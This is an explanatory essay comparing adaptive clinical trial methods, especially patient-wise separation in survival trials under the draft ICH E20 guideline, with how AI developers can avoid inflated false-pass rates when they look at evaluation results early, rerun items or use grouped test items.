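# Splitting AI evaluation items the way adaptive clinical trials separate patients, and what it costs in statistical power

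## Why an early look at the results can spoil the final test

The design of an adaptive clinical trial may change partway through, after an analysis of the data gathered so far. The team might stop early, recruit more patients than planned, or drop one of two doses. Drug regulators and drug companies agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which issued a draft guideline in June 2025, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*. The draft allows only changes that the trial's protocol provided for from the start. Statisticians have worked for decades on which changes leave the trial's final test trustworthy, and on how to correct the test when a change would make it unreliable.

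Developers of AI models face a similar problem. Before replacing one model with another, a developer can run both on an evaluation suite, a set of test questions and tasks, and nothing prevents anyone from reading the results before the run ends. Developers have good reasons to look early. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the records of 206 vision-language models and found that stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost of the full evaluation.

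An interim look is an inspection of the results before the evaluation has finished, when it may influence what happens next. It does harm only if the developer acts on what it showed and then applies a test whose guarantee assumes that nobody did.

### An evaluation as a statistical test

An item is one test question or task, together with its scoring rule. Suppose a developer runs a new model and the deployed one on the same 400 items and scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each item, the developer subtracts the deployed model's score from the new model's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The average of the 400 differences is the observed gain.

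The developer wants to know whether the new model is better on questions of this kind, including ones nobody wrote down. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The true gain is the average difference between the models over that population, and the observed gain varies around it depending on which items are drawn. In Miller's worked example with two fictional models, a lead of 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions is distinguishable from chance, while a deficit of 3.1 points on 164 coding problems is not.

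The standard error, which measures the scatter, equals the standard deviation of the per-item differences divided by the square root of the number of items. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 400 items, it is 0.5/20 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for a suite on which the models get about half the items right. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many evaluations the variance of the per-item difference is close to accuracy × (1 − accuracy) when each model answers each question once. At 50% accuracy, that gives a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation would be 0.4 and the standard error 2 points. If each model had its own 400 items instead of sharing the same ones, one might draw an easier set, and the standard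 error at 50% accuracy would rise to about 3.5 points.

The final verdict is a statistical test, specified in advance, that determines whether the new model is deployed. Its null hypothesis is that the new model is no better than the deployed one. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gain at least as large as the one observed if the true gain were zero. The developer approves the new model if the p-value is at most 0.025, a one-sided level because only a gain in the new model's favour can lead to approval. The observed gain must therefore be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 4.9 points on 400 items.

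A false pass, or type I error, is the approval of a model that does not meet the standard. A level of 0.025 caps its probability at 2.5%. Power measures how well a test avoids the opposite mistake, rejecting a model that deserved approval. It is the probability that the test approves a model that truly exceeds the standard by a stated margin. For example, a margin of 7 points is 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.84 more than the 1.96 needed for approval. If the measured gain is normally distributed around that margin, the test approves the model about 80% of the time.

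So the 400-item suite has about 80% power to detect a true gain of 7 points. Eighty per cent is a common target, and the power calculator in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates how many items a developer needs to reach it. Detecting a gain of half that size, 3.5 points, with the same power takes four times as many items, or 1,600.

### Choosing the number of items after seeing the first 200

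Suppose the developer looks at the results after 200 items. The standard error at that point is about 3.5 points, so a gain of 6.9 points would be significant if the evaluation had been meant to end there. The developer has not committed to a plan for the rest and makes choices that might seem sensible. If the gain exceeds 6.9 points, the developer stops and releases the new model. If it is between 4 and 6.9 points, the developer runs the remaining 200 items as planned. If it is below 4 points, the developer decides that the suite was too small to show anything and adds 800 items, for a total of 1,000. In every case, the developer pools all the items and applies the ordinary test with a threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

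A test with 200, 400 or 1,000 items has a false-pass rate of 2.5% if the developer chooses the size beforehand. The table shows what happens when the size depends on the interim gain, for a new model whose true gain is exactly zero. Each percentage is a share of all evaluations of such a model.

| Gain on the first 200 items | Further items | False passes, size chosen after the look | False passes, 400 items in every case |
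|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6.9 points | 0 | 2.50% | 0.84% |
| 4 to 6.9 points | 200 | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| Below 4 points | 800 | 1.35% | 0.61% |
| All results | | 4.9% | 2.5% |

The false-pass rate has nearly doubled, even though every p-value came from a standard formula correctly applied. In the top row, a worthless upgrade starts with a gain above 6.9 points by luck in 2.5% of evaluations. Only about a third of these would still have passed if the developer had continued to 400 items, but stopping early approves them all. In the bottom row, a poor start makes up half of a 400-item total but only a fifth of a 1,000-item total, so the extra 800 items dilute the bad luck and give the model something close to a second attempt. Early stopping contributes more to the increase in this example, since the rate would still be 4.2% without the 800-item extension.

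How bad can it get? Let n₁ be the number of items already run, n₂ the number still to come, and z the interim gain divided by its standard error. Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015), in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment*, give the probability that the pooled test then ends in a false pass when the true effect is zero:

1 − Φ( 1.96 × √((n₁ + n₂)/n₂) − z × √(n₁/n₂) )

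Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A developer determined to get approval would choose n₂ to maximize the probability of a false pass. They would run no further items if z is 1.96 or more, and as many as the budget allows if z is zero or negative. In between, the best choice is n₁ × ((1.96/z)² − 1). For instance, after an interim gain of 3 points on 200 items, the best choice is 867 further items, which raises the probability of a false pass to 3.9%, from 2.7% with the planned 200.

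This worst-case strategy has a false-pass rate of 0.025 + ¼e^(−1.96²/2), or 0.0616, averaged over every possible interim result. Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials*, list the same figure and credit it to Proschan and Hunsberger (1995). The rate is about two and a half times the nominal 0.025, consistent with the warning in ICH's draft guideline that changing the sample size in response to the estimated treatment effect can more than double the type I error probability if the analysis ignores the change.

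Graf and colleagues do not think a real trial could reach that maximum, because the experimenter would have to follow the worst rule at every possible interim result, and some of those results require an infinitely large second stage. They advise against correcting for the maximum because the correction would be far too strict. That seems right, but it offers a developer only limited reassurance, since the rule in the table reached 4.9% without going beyond 1,000 items and without any intention to cheat.

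Each additional look at the results adds to the risk of a false positive. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper about online experiments that compare two versions of a product, cites a theoretical result that an experimenter who keeps testing and stops the first time the p-value drops below a fixed threshold can have a type I error rate of 100%, given unlimited data. The paper also simulates a more careful experimenter, who stops only when the p-value is low and a sample-size calculation based on the effect observed so far indicates that there are enough data. By 10,000 observations, that experimenter's error rate is more than twice the nominal rate. Someone who adds items to an evaluation in batches and retests after each batch is in much the same position.

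### Changes that do no harm

Broberg (2013), in *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size does not inflate*, proves that enlarging a trial after an interim look does not spoil the final test if the interim result is promising enough. It is enough that z exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the fraction of the planned data already collected. With 200 of 400 items run, the condition is met when z exceeds 1.39, which corresponds to a gain of 4.9 points.

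The reason is the same dilution as before, but here it lowers the model's chance of passing. After an interim gain of 6 points, a new model with no true gain has a 14% chance of a false pass if the developer runs the planned 200 further items, and a 9% chance with 800. Abandoning an evaluation that is going badly is also harmless, because it then cannot end in approval.

A developer who only ever extends evaluations that are going well, and never approves early, could therefore keep the ordinary test. The developer in the table did roughly the reverse. I suspect

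 the suite was too small, a developer may think after a disappointing start, and the thought comes less readily after a good one. There is a further difficulty. The false-pass rate depends on what the developer would have done after every possible interim result, and a finished evaluation shows only what happened after one. Without a rule on record from before the look, nobody can work out the rate afterwards.

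### Two ways to keep the verdict valid

One remedy is to keep the early data out of the final test. The developer can use the first 200 items for any purpose, including deciding how many more to run, but the final test uses only the new items. If the developer fixes the number of new items before running them and applies the ordinary test to them once, the 2.5% cap holds whatever the early items showed.

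The other remedy is to include the early data in a test that stays valid despite the look. Arviv and colleagues propose sequential testing for AI evaluations, which sets a stricter passing threshold at each look to keep the overall false-pass rate at the chosen level. For trials that change their size midway, *Improving interim decisions in randomized trials by exploiting information on short-term outcomes* (2019) describes computing separate test statistics from the data before and after the look, then combining them. This method requires keeping the stages apart, so patient-wise separation allows each patient's data to contribute to only one stage's p-value.

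Leaving the early items out is simple, but then those 200 results add nothing to the power of the final test. Counting them avoids that waste, provided that the early and late results come from the same model. They may not, because a developer who has read the first 200 results can change the model as well as the number of items. The questions to settle are when a deployment decision requires fresh items, when the old ones can be counted, and how much power each choice loses.

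## How patient-wise separation works in clinical trials

Keeping the stages of a trial apart is easy when outcomes arrive quickly. If doctors can measure a drug's effect the next morning, each patient's result falls on the same side of the interim look as their treatment. A model's score on a test item also arrives quickly enough for this. In many cancer trials, however, the outcome is the time until death, and many patients are still alive at the interim look. These patients have already contributed some months of survival data, and they will contribute more, perhaps including a death, after the design has changed.

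Patient-wise separation divides a trial by patient instead of by date. Magirr, Jaki and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Sample Size Reassessment and Hypothesis Testing in Adaptive Survival Trials*, but other statisticians had worked it out a few years earlier.

### Why dividing a survival trial by date can fail

The standard comparison in a survival trial is the logrank test, which compares the number of deaths in the control arm with the number expected if both arms had the same death rate. If the new treatment has no effect and the arms are equal in size, the difference between these two numbers has a mean of zero and a variance of about a quarter of the total number of deaths. After 100 deaths the standard deviation is 5, so 9.8 more control deaths than expected is just significant at the one-sided 0.025 level. Power depends on the number of deaths, not the number of patients, so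 a team enlarges a survival trial by raising the number of deaths at which it will end.

If the treatment has no effect, the excess in deaths that builds up after the interim look is independent of the excess before it. Adaptive survival tests from the early 2000s relied on this property, called independent increments. They assigned each death to a stage according to whether it occurred before or after the look. The team had been observing many of the same patients in both stages, but this did not seem to matter.

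Peter Bauer and Martin Posch pointed out the flaw in a 2004 letter to *Statistics in Medicine*. The tests are valid if the team bases its decision only on the interim logrank result and on information about patients who have already died. Other information about patients who are still alive, such as tumour progression (the growth or spread of a cancer despite treatment), may predict who will die next, so using it can make the tests invalid.

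Suppose that a new therapy has no effect on survival, but by chance more tumours have progressed in the control arm. The team can predict from this that about 36 of the next 60 deaths will be control patients, while the logrank test assumes 30. The standard deviation for 60 deaths is 3.9, so the expected excess of 6 favours the useless therapy by about one and a half standard deviations. The team can end the trial after those 60 deaths to preserve this advantage. If more tumours had progressed in the treatment arm instead, it could have prolonged the trial until later deaths diluted the disadvantage. Using progression data to choose the number of deaths therefore produces extra false positives, whereas keeping the planned number would not, because chance favours each arm equally often.

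Bauer and Posch showed that the type I error rate can rise substantially in this way. ICH warns of the same problem in section 5.4 of its draft guideline, and adds that it can occur even with test statistics designed for adaptive trials. One solution is to show the decision-makers only the logrank result. This is a demanding restriction, because people deciding whether to prolong a cancer trial would normally want to know about progression and side effects too.

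### Separating the stages by patient

Patient-wise separation lets the team look at everything. As Magirr and colleagues describe it, the procedure goes like this:

1. Before the trial starts, the team chooses two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose squares add up to 1. It also fixes the point at which the follow-up of first-stage patients will end for the purposes of the test.
2. At the interim look, everyone recruited so far becomes a first-stage patient for good, including those still alive. The team may examine any data on them and change the plan for the second stage, without following a rule written beforehand.
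3. When the fixed end point arrives, the team runs a logrank test on the first-stage patients alone. This gives p₁.
4. The team runs a separate logrank test on the patients recruited after the look. This gives p₂.
5. The team combines the two p-values and declares the treatment effective if Z exceeds 1.96:

Z = w₁Φ⁻¹(1 − p₁) + w₂Φ⁻¹(1 − p₂)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the previous section. It turns a p-value back into a number of standard errors, so a p-value of 0.025 becomes 1.96 and one of 0.5 becomes 0. Statisticians call the formula the weighted inverse-normal combination.

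To see why this works, suppose the treatment has no effect. The second-stage patients had not joined the trial when the team looked at the data, so nothing the team saw can predict how they will fare. Whatever the team decides, p₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The same is true of p₁, because the team can no longer change who is in the first stage or when their follow-up ends. Each p-value therefore converts into a standard normal variable, and the two variables are independent. If the squared weights add up to 1, the weighted sum Z is also standard normal, so it has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 1.96.

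The argument fails if the team sets the weights after the look, since it could then give more weight to whichever stage had better results by chance. It also fails if the team chooses the end of first-stage follow-up after the look, since it could then use progression data to pick a favourable moment, as Bauer and Posch described. However, the team doesn't need to know p₁ at the look, so it can plan the second stage even if most first-stage patients are still alive.

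Patient-wise separation includes the early patients' results in the final test through p₁, often giving them more weight than the later patients' results.

### Two ways to fix the end of follow-up

Magirr and colleagues illustrate the method with a trial comparing chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus radiotherapy. Doctors expect half the patients on chemotherapy alone to survive 14 months and would consider an increase to 20 months worthwhile. The trial needs about 248 deaths to detect that improvement with 80% power. If it recruits 8 patients a month and the interim analysis comes after 23 months, the first stage will include 184 patients, who should account for about 149 of the first 248 deaths.

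Jenkins, Stone and Jennison (2011) fix the number of first-stage deaths directly. In this trial, they would end first-stage follow-up at the 149th death among first-stage patients, whenever that occurred. The other 99 planned deaths would come from second-stage patients. Each stage's squared weight is its share of the planned deaths, which is 149/248 (60%) for the first stage and 99/248 (40%) for the second.

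At the interim look, the team may raise the second-stage target from 99 deaths to, say, 200. The weights stay the same, so each second-stage death now counts for less than a first-stage one. This loses little information, since the 349 deaths in the enlarged trial provide about as much as 338 equally weighted deaths would.

Irle and Schäfer (2012) start from an ordinary logrank test, here planned for 248 deaths. If the team changes nothing, it runs that test and counts every death. If the team decides to prolong the trial, it waits until the 248th death to record the first-stage result. It then calculates the conditional error, the probability that the original test would have been significant, given the first-stage result and assuming no treatment effect. This probability becomes the significance level for the second stage. The overall type I error rate stays at 2.5% because the new test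 has the same chance of a false positive as the test it replaces.

*Adaptive Survival Trials* (Magirr, Jaki and colleagues, 2018), another version of the paper, gives a simulated example. The trial recruited 295 patients in six months, and after a look at the results, its target was raised from 248 deaths to 350. At the 248th death, 151 of the deaths were among first-stage patients, and the logrank test on those patients gave p₁ = 0.108. These figures give a conditional error of 0.056. (The paper prints 0.213, apparently by mistake, since its own formula and cut-off both imply 0.056.) At 350 deaths, the second-stage result was p₂ = 0.071, which is above 0.056, so the trial failed to show a benefit.

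Magirr and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to the inverse-normal test. The squared weights are each stage's share of the first 248 deaths, 151/248 and 97/248. Putting the two p-values into the formula gives Z = 1.88, just short of 1.96.

The two methods differ in what the trial team may change and when. Irle and Schäfer's method lets the team take an interim look without scheduling it in advance. But the team may not speed up or extend recruitment before the date on which the 248th death would have occurred under the original plan, because a trial that recruits differently can no longer observe that date. Irle and Schäfer thought these changes were allowed, and Magirr and colleagues correct them. Jenkins and colleagues' method avoids the problem by counting only deaths among first-stage patients, so later recruitment does not affect when their follow-up ends.

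### The deaths that go uncounted

If the team prolongs the trial, it will go on recording deaths among the first-stage patients after the fixed end point. These deaths cannot enter p₁, and they cannot enter p₂ either, because the patients belong to the first stage.

In the chemotherapy trial, the number of uncounted first-stage deaths is modest. If the trial ran to its maximum of 100 months, about 179 first-stage patients would have died, 30 of them too late to count. Magirr and colleagues also consider a version that recruits 50 patients a month, with the interim analysis after 8 months and a maximum length of 30 months. Its first stage has 400 patients. About 169 of them would be among the first 248 deaths in the trial, and 264 would have died by month 30, so up to 95 first-stage deaths, more than a third, would go uncounted.

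When the team decides how far to extend a trial, it can easily overlook that deaths among first-stage patients after the cut-off don't count. In the simulated trial, the team raised the target by 102 deaths, from 248 to 350. But 48 of the additional deaths were in this group, so the number of deaths that counted rose by only 54.

Including those 48 deaths would have raised Z from 1.88 to 2.69. The simulation gave both arms the same death rate at first, then increased the rate in the control arm until it was nearly double after 20 months. The benefit of the new treatment therefore showed most strongly late in the follow-up, and the test left out much of that period. This is one simulated trial, built to show the problem at its worst, and Magirr and colleagues note that an ordinary logrank test is also inefficient when the arms diverge late. Still, doctors often want to know about long-term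 survival, and the test leaves out later deaths among the patients with the longest follow-up.

The team usually also loses the chance to stop early for success, because p₁ is not available until the fixed end point and so cannot be used to declare the treatment effective at the interim look. A method published by Jörgens and colleagues in 2019 makes it easier to declare success earlier, but it too leaves some deaths out of the final test.

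When every patient has the same short follow-up, no deaths go uncounted and the team does not have to choose a cut-off. If the outcome is measured four months after treatment, the team can wait until every first-stage patient has reached four months and then calculate p₁ from all their results.

### Putting the late deaths back

Calculating the first-stage result from all the deaths recorded by the end of the trial, without changing the rest of the formula, is a problem because the end date depends on what the team saw at the interim look. Magirr and colleagues worked out how serious this problem could be by imagining a team that can predict from its interim data the exact day on which the first-stage result will peak, and arranges for the trial to end then.

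With a nominal rate of 0.025, the worst-case type I error rate is 0.044 in the slow-recruitment version of the chemotherapy trial and 0.060 in the fast one. Across the wider range of tabulated designs, it reaches 0.155, when the first stage has a weight of 0.9 and only a tenth of its eventual deaths have occurred by the cut-off. The risk grows with the weight of the first stage and the number of deaths still to come, because a longer wait gives more chances to stop when the results look good by chance.

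No real team has such foresight, so these figures are upper bounds. The true error rate depends on how well progression and other early signs predict death, and on how the team uses them. Nobody can state either in advance, so a sponsor who wants a guarantee has to plan for the worst case.

Magirr and colleagues construct a test that counts every death and raises the cut-off above 1.96 by enough to hold the worst-case error rate at 0.025. In the simulated trial, the cut-off was 2.41. The full-data result of 2.69 exceeded it, so this test would have detected the benefit that the other test missed.

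That is not the usual outcome. One can estimate from the tabulated cut-offs that the slow-recruitment trial would need a Z about 0.25 higher than before. Counting all 30 late deaths would raise the expected Z by only about 0.16, even if the treatment worked as well as the doctors hoped, so including them would reduce the trial's power.

Fast recruitment leaves more late deaths to recover. If the treatment works as well as planned, the 95 late deaths add about 0.48 to the expected Z, more than the rise of about 0.4 in the cut-off. But a team seldom has reason to prolong a trial of a treatment that is working that well. If the true effect is two-thirds of the planned one, the gain shrinks to about 0.32, which is again less than the rise in the cut-off.

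The trial also loses power if it ends on schedule. The team must announce the higher cut-off at the start and keep to it even if they leave the trial unchanged and so have no late deaths to add. A trial planned for 80% power would then have about 73% with slow recruitment and about two-thirds with fast recruitment. Most sponsors would do better to ignore the late deaths.

### A choice among four methods

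Magirr and colleagues compare the methods on four properties that a sponsor would like to have together. None of the methods has all four.

| Method | Type I error rate guaranteed | All interim data may guide changes | All deaths count | Power preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stages divided by date, using independent increments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B. Patient-wise separation with a fixed end of first-stage follow-up | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
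| C. Patient-wise separation with late deaths put back and the usual cut-off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D. Patient-wise separation with late deaths put back and a higher cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Method A remains a reasonable choice for a team that can do without the other interim data. The VALOR trial, which tested the drug vosaroxin in acute myeloid leukaemia, is an example. Earlier results suggested that 375 deaths might be enough to confirm a benefit. Detecting a smaller but still worthwhile benefit would have taken more than 500 deaths, and the sponsor could not afford to commit to a trial of that size. It started with a target of 375 deaths and planned an interim look at which promising results would bring in more money. The results were promising after 173 deaths, and the target rose to 562 deaths.

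The final analysis combined weighted logrank results from before and after the interim look. It was valid because a rule written beforehand set the new target using only the interim hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two arms. Magirr and colleagues point out that the type I error rate could have risen if disease progression had influenced the decision.

Some statisticians object to enlarging a trial this way. They have shown that a trial planned to be large from the start, but stopped early if the results are good, can match the enlarged trial's power with fewer patients on average. They are right about efficiency, but they assume that the sponsor can commit to the large trial at the outset. Mehta and Pocock (2011) answer that the real advantage of an adaptive trial is that the sponsor can invest in stages, which VALOR's sponsor needed to do.

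Even when the statistical test is valid, people's reactions to a change in the trial can affect its results. Doctors who hear that a trial has grown may infer that the treatment is working and begin to manage or assess their patients differently. Because of this risk, the European Medicines Agency asked in a 2007 paper for the main analysis to be stratified by whether patients joined before or after the change.

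### Counting every death with a model of the disease

Method A fails when the team uses progression data because the logrank test does not account for progression. The test treats a patient whose tumour has spread and a patient in remission as equally likely to die next, although the team can tell from the progression data that they are not. In *Confirmatory Adaptive Hypothesis Tests in Markovian Illness-Death Models*, Schmidt and Danzer (2025) modify the test so that the team can use these data safely.

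Schmidt and Danzer treat each patient as being in one of three states: alive without progression, alive after progression, or dead. Patients can die in either living state, at different rates. Schmidt and Danzer estimate the death rates separately for the two groups and use them to reconstruct overall survival. They compare each death with the risk in the patient's current state, so the progression data the team has already seen no longer help it predict how the result will develop. Independent increments then hold even for someone who knows every progression and death so far. First-stage patients can contribute to the test both before and after the interim look, every death counts, and the team can declare success early.

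The method depends on a Markov assumption about how the disease develops. Under this assumption, two patients who are alive 18 months after joining the trial have the same risk of dying in the next month, even if one patient's tumour progressed in month 3 and the other's in month 17. Schmidt and Danzer consider the assumption clinically sensible, but it would be wrong for a cancer that tends to kill within a few months of progression, whenever progression occurs. Their proof of type I error control would then no longer apply. They suggest that future versions could use weaker assumptions.

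The team also faces limits that patient-wise separation does not impose. Only progression and survival may guide the changes. If the team also acts on a blood test or on side effects in living patients, Bauer and Posch's problem returns. For the tests of overall survival alone, the team must write down its rule before the look, because the cut-off for the final test depends on it. One example is a rule to continue recruiting for 36 months only if progression-free survival is better in the new treatment's arm by a set percentage and the deaths so far also favour the new treatment. An unexpected safety problem could make a doctor want to depart from such a rule, but the guarantee would not hold if the team did so.

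Schmidt and Danzer criticise patient-wise separation for leaving out data or losing power. Their method avoids both problems if a team can accept its conditions. They derive the formulas for calculating power but do not use them to compare the two approaches, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Patient-wise separation is still the safer choice for a team that wants to react to anything it finds.

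### What regulators accept

Magirr and colleagues write that regulators usually find it unacceptable to ignore recorded deaths, even when the test controls its error rate. The section on survival trials in the draft ICH guideline does not prohibit the practice, though a firm prohibition would count heavily against method B.

Section 5.4 of the draft says that adaptive designs are simplest when each participant takes part in only one stage, and it gives three options for when that is impossible. The sponsor can commit to a rule based only on the primary outcome, as VALOR's sponsor did. It can plan a larger trial with the option of stopping early. Or it can define the stages by who enrolled before and after the interim look, and fix the follow-up time or number of deaths for each stage in advance. This last option is patient-wise separation, though the draft does not use that name. If read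 strictly, it is narrower than the method of Jenkins and colleagues, who let the team choose the number of second-stage deaths at the interim look.

The draft does not discuss how to handle deaths among first-stage patients after the cut-off. The nearest guidance is in section 4.1, on trials that stop early because the treatment has succeeded. Data keep arriving after such a decision, as staff check records and patients complete visits. ICH asks sponsors to report both the interim analysis and an analysis of all the available data, and to investigate if the estimated effect changes between them. A sponsor using patient-wise separation would be wise to do something similar. It could base the verdict on the planned test and report the late deaths alongside it. This would at least reveal a case like the simulated trial, where the planned test missed about a third of the excess deaths in the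 control arm.

The guideline still appears to be a draft, so the wording of both sections could still change. The US Food and Drug Administration published ICH's text in September 2025 with the label "Not for implementation". *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported on the council's next steps after its June 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro and did not mention E20 among the guidelines adopted or moving forward. The council met again in November, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reported the adoption of a guideline on drug stability testing. No announcement of a final E20 was found as of early December 2026.

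## Which parts of the rule carry over from patients to test items

ICH wrote its guideline for trials in people, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent for AI test suites, so the comparison below is an argument from analogy. Wang comes closest to making this comparison, noting that evaluation questions have a fixed identity, which lets researchers repeat an experiment on the same subjects anywhere.

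| In a trial | In an evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Item, or group of related items | A developer can run an item again |
| New treatment and control | New model and deployed model | Every item gets both |
| Follow-up | Repeated runs, unfinished tasks, answers awaiting grades | Often absent |
| Recruitment | Drawing or writing new items | No randomization protects the comparison |

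A patient in a two-arm trial receives one treatment, and doctors cannot undo it to try the other. But a test item can go to both models, because neither run affects the other. Both scores then belong to the same stage, and the developer subtracts one from the other as before.

Recruitment carries over less well. A trial assigns each new patient to an arm at random, so a useless treatment shows no benefit on average even if the later patients are healthier than the earlier ones. An evaluation lacks this protection. Suppose the new model is 10 points better than the deployed one at coding and 10 points worse at legal questions, and users will ask for equal amounts of each. A developer who notices this after 200 items and adds 200 coding items will measure a second-stage gain of about 10 points, although the true gain is zero. New items have to come from the same population as the old ones,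 and the interim results must not influence how they are chosen. A random draw from a pool written before the interim analysis meets this condition. Items written afterwards meet it only if the writers follow the original instructions and have not seen the results.

### The fixed suite or the wider range of tasks

A score can support claims about two kinds of accuracy, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the suite, and generalized accuracy is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

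In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. In their data, an analyst who treats one model's 495 runs as independent results gets an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for these 99.

Some researchers prefer the narrower claim, which covers only the items in the test set. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) calls this natural in auditing and benchmarking, where evaluators often build the set in advance and treat it as the population of interest. Wang thinks it suits only special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Wang's view fits deployment better, because users will bring their own questions, so a verdict on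 deployment should cover the wider range of tasks.

This choice also determines what counts as new evidence. For a claim about the fixed suite, a second run of an old item is new evidence, because chance affects only how the model answers. For the wider claim, chance also affects which items are in the suite, and a second run uses the same item again. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states the general principle that the independent unit depends on the claim.

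### Results that arrive late

Most test items give their results immediately. If each model answers each item once, dividing the evaluation by date or by item produces the same two stages, so the problem that led statisticians to patient-wise separation does not arise.

Dependence between the stages returns when a developer runs a set of items, looks at the results, then runs the same items again and treats the second run as a second stage. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of one item. With equal weights, the combined statistic Z then has a variance of 1 + ρ instead of 1, so it exceeds 1.96 too often.

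Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.74 between runs of the same model on the same problem. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so the next run can be predicted fairly well from the first. A correlation of 0.74 would raise the false-pass rate from 2.5% to 6.9% in a test of whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark, even if the developer changed nothing after the interim look.

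A comparison of two models is affected less, because subtracting their scores removes much of the difficulty that the models share. Wang's figures for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, imply a correlation below about 0.2 for the difference between two typical models, which would keep the false-pass rate to at most 3.7%. The correlation also varies with the task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 in single-agent scores, based on running AI agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use.

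The remedy is to keep all runs of an item in the stage where the developer first ran it and average them into one score. The developer should set the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, someone could keep rerunning the first-stage items until their average looked good.

Long tasks bring back the problem in a form closer to the cancer trials. An agent may need hours to repair a piece of software, and the developer can read its log while it works. Suppose 30 tasks are unfinished at the interim look. On 12 of them the new model has a working solution and the deployed model is stuck, and on 4 the reverse is true. If these leads hold and the developer counts the 30 tasks in a second stage of 100, the new model starts that stage 8 points ahead. With a standard error of 5 points, that is a lead of 1.6 standard errors before any new task begins. The developer can then choose the number of tasks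 based on the logs, as the team in Bauer and Posch's example could with tumour progression.

Tasks that started before the look therefore stay in the first stage, and p₁ is calculated only after they finish. This requires a time limit set beforehand, which serves the same purpose as the fixed end of follow-up in a trial. Mustahsan and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per query and scored a timeout as a wrong answer. Because the limit applies to each task separately, every task is counted, unlike the late deaths that concerned Magirr and colleagues. Leaving out the unfinished tasks would be a mistake, since slow tasks are often hard.

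Human grading causes a similar delay. An expert may need a week to mark 200 long answers, during which the developer can read them and guess the marks. These items also belong to the first stage. The graders should not know the interim result or which model wrote an answer, for the same reason that doctors should not infer from a trial's growth that the treatment is working. The developer also may not revise the scoring rule after reading the answers, because that would amount to choosing p₁.

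Automatic graders are faster, but having one rate the same item repeatedly adds little new information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt and found that ten ratings of one item gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

### Items that belong together

Results on two different items can be almost as closely correlated as two runs of the same item. In GSM-Symbolic, a suite of school mathematics problems, each template generates many variants. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on the suite and found a correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same template. If a developer puts one variant of each template in the first stage and another in the second, the first-stage results predict the second-stage results as well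 as a rerun did in Zhou and colleagues' data, and the false-pass rate for a pass mark is again about 6.9%.

A weak link can do nearly as much harm if the groups are large. Suppose each group contributes m items to each stage, and two items from one group have a correlation of ρ. A group's average score in one stage has a shared part with variance ρ and a part of its own with variance (1 − ρ)/m, where the variance of a single item is 1. The correlation between the two stages is then

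mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each group supplies m items to each stage, the correlation between the stages equals ρ when m is 1 and approaches 1 as m grows. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.037 between tasks from the same repository. Yet if each repository supplied 20 tasks to each stage, the correlation between the stages would be 0.43, and the false-pass rate for a pass mark would be 5.1%. This calculation assumes that the developer has correctly adjusted each stage's standard error for the groups.

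Without that adjustment the error is worse. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found the correct standard error to be three times the naive one. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, built 6,684 items from 115 templates and adjusted its standard errors by template.

All these cases call for the same rule, item-wise separation. All results on an item, or on a group of related items, belong to the stage in which the developer first ran that item or any item in the group. As with patients, the rule keeps early results and assigns them to p₁.

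Deciding what counts as a group takes care. Qiu first divided GSM-Symbolic's templates within each difficulty level. But the easy and hard templates came from the same 100 original questions, so in each of 20 random splits, between 28 and 37 questions ended up on both sides. Qiu then divided the suite by original question. The leak had barely affected the main predictions, though it changed a noisier estimate based on 16 attempts per problem. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI graders, describes a similar mistake. Its factuality items came in pairs, one true and one false statement from the same record, but the analysis script did not read the field that recorded the pairing. As a result, the script's intervals were not adjusted for source, although it labelled them as adjusted. Correcting the error did not change any conclusions.

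In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum asks manufacturers to keep test data independent of training data, and to consider patients, sites and data acquisition as possible sources of dependence. The equivalents for test items would include the source document, the repository, the template and perhaps the person who wrote the item.

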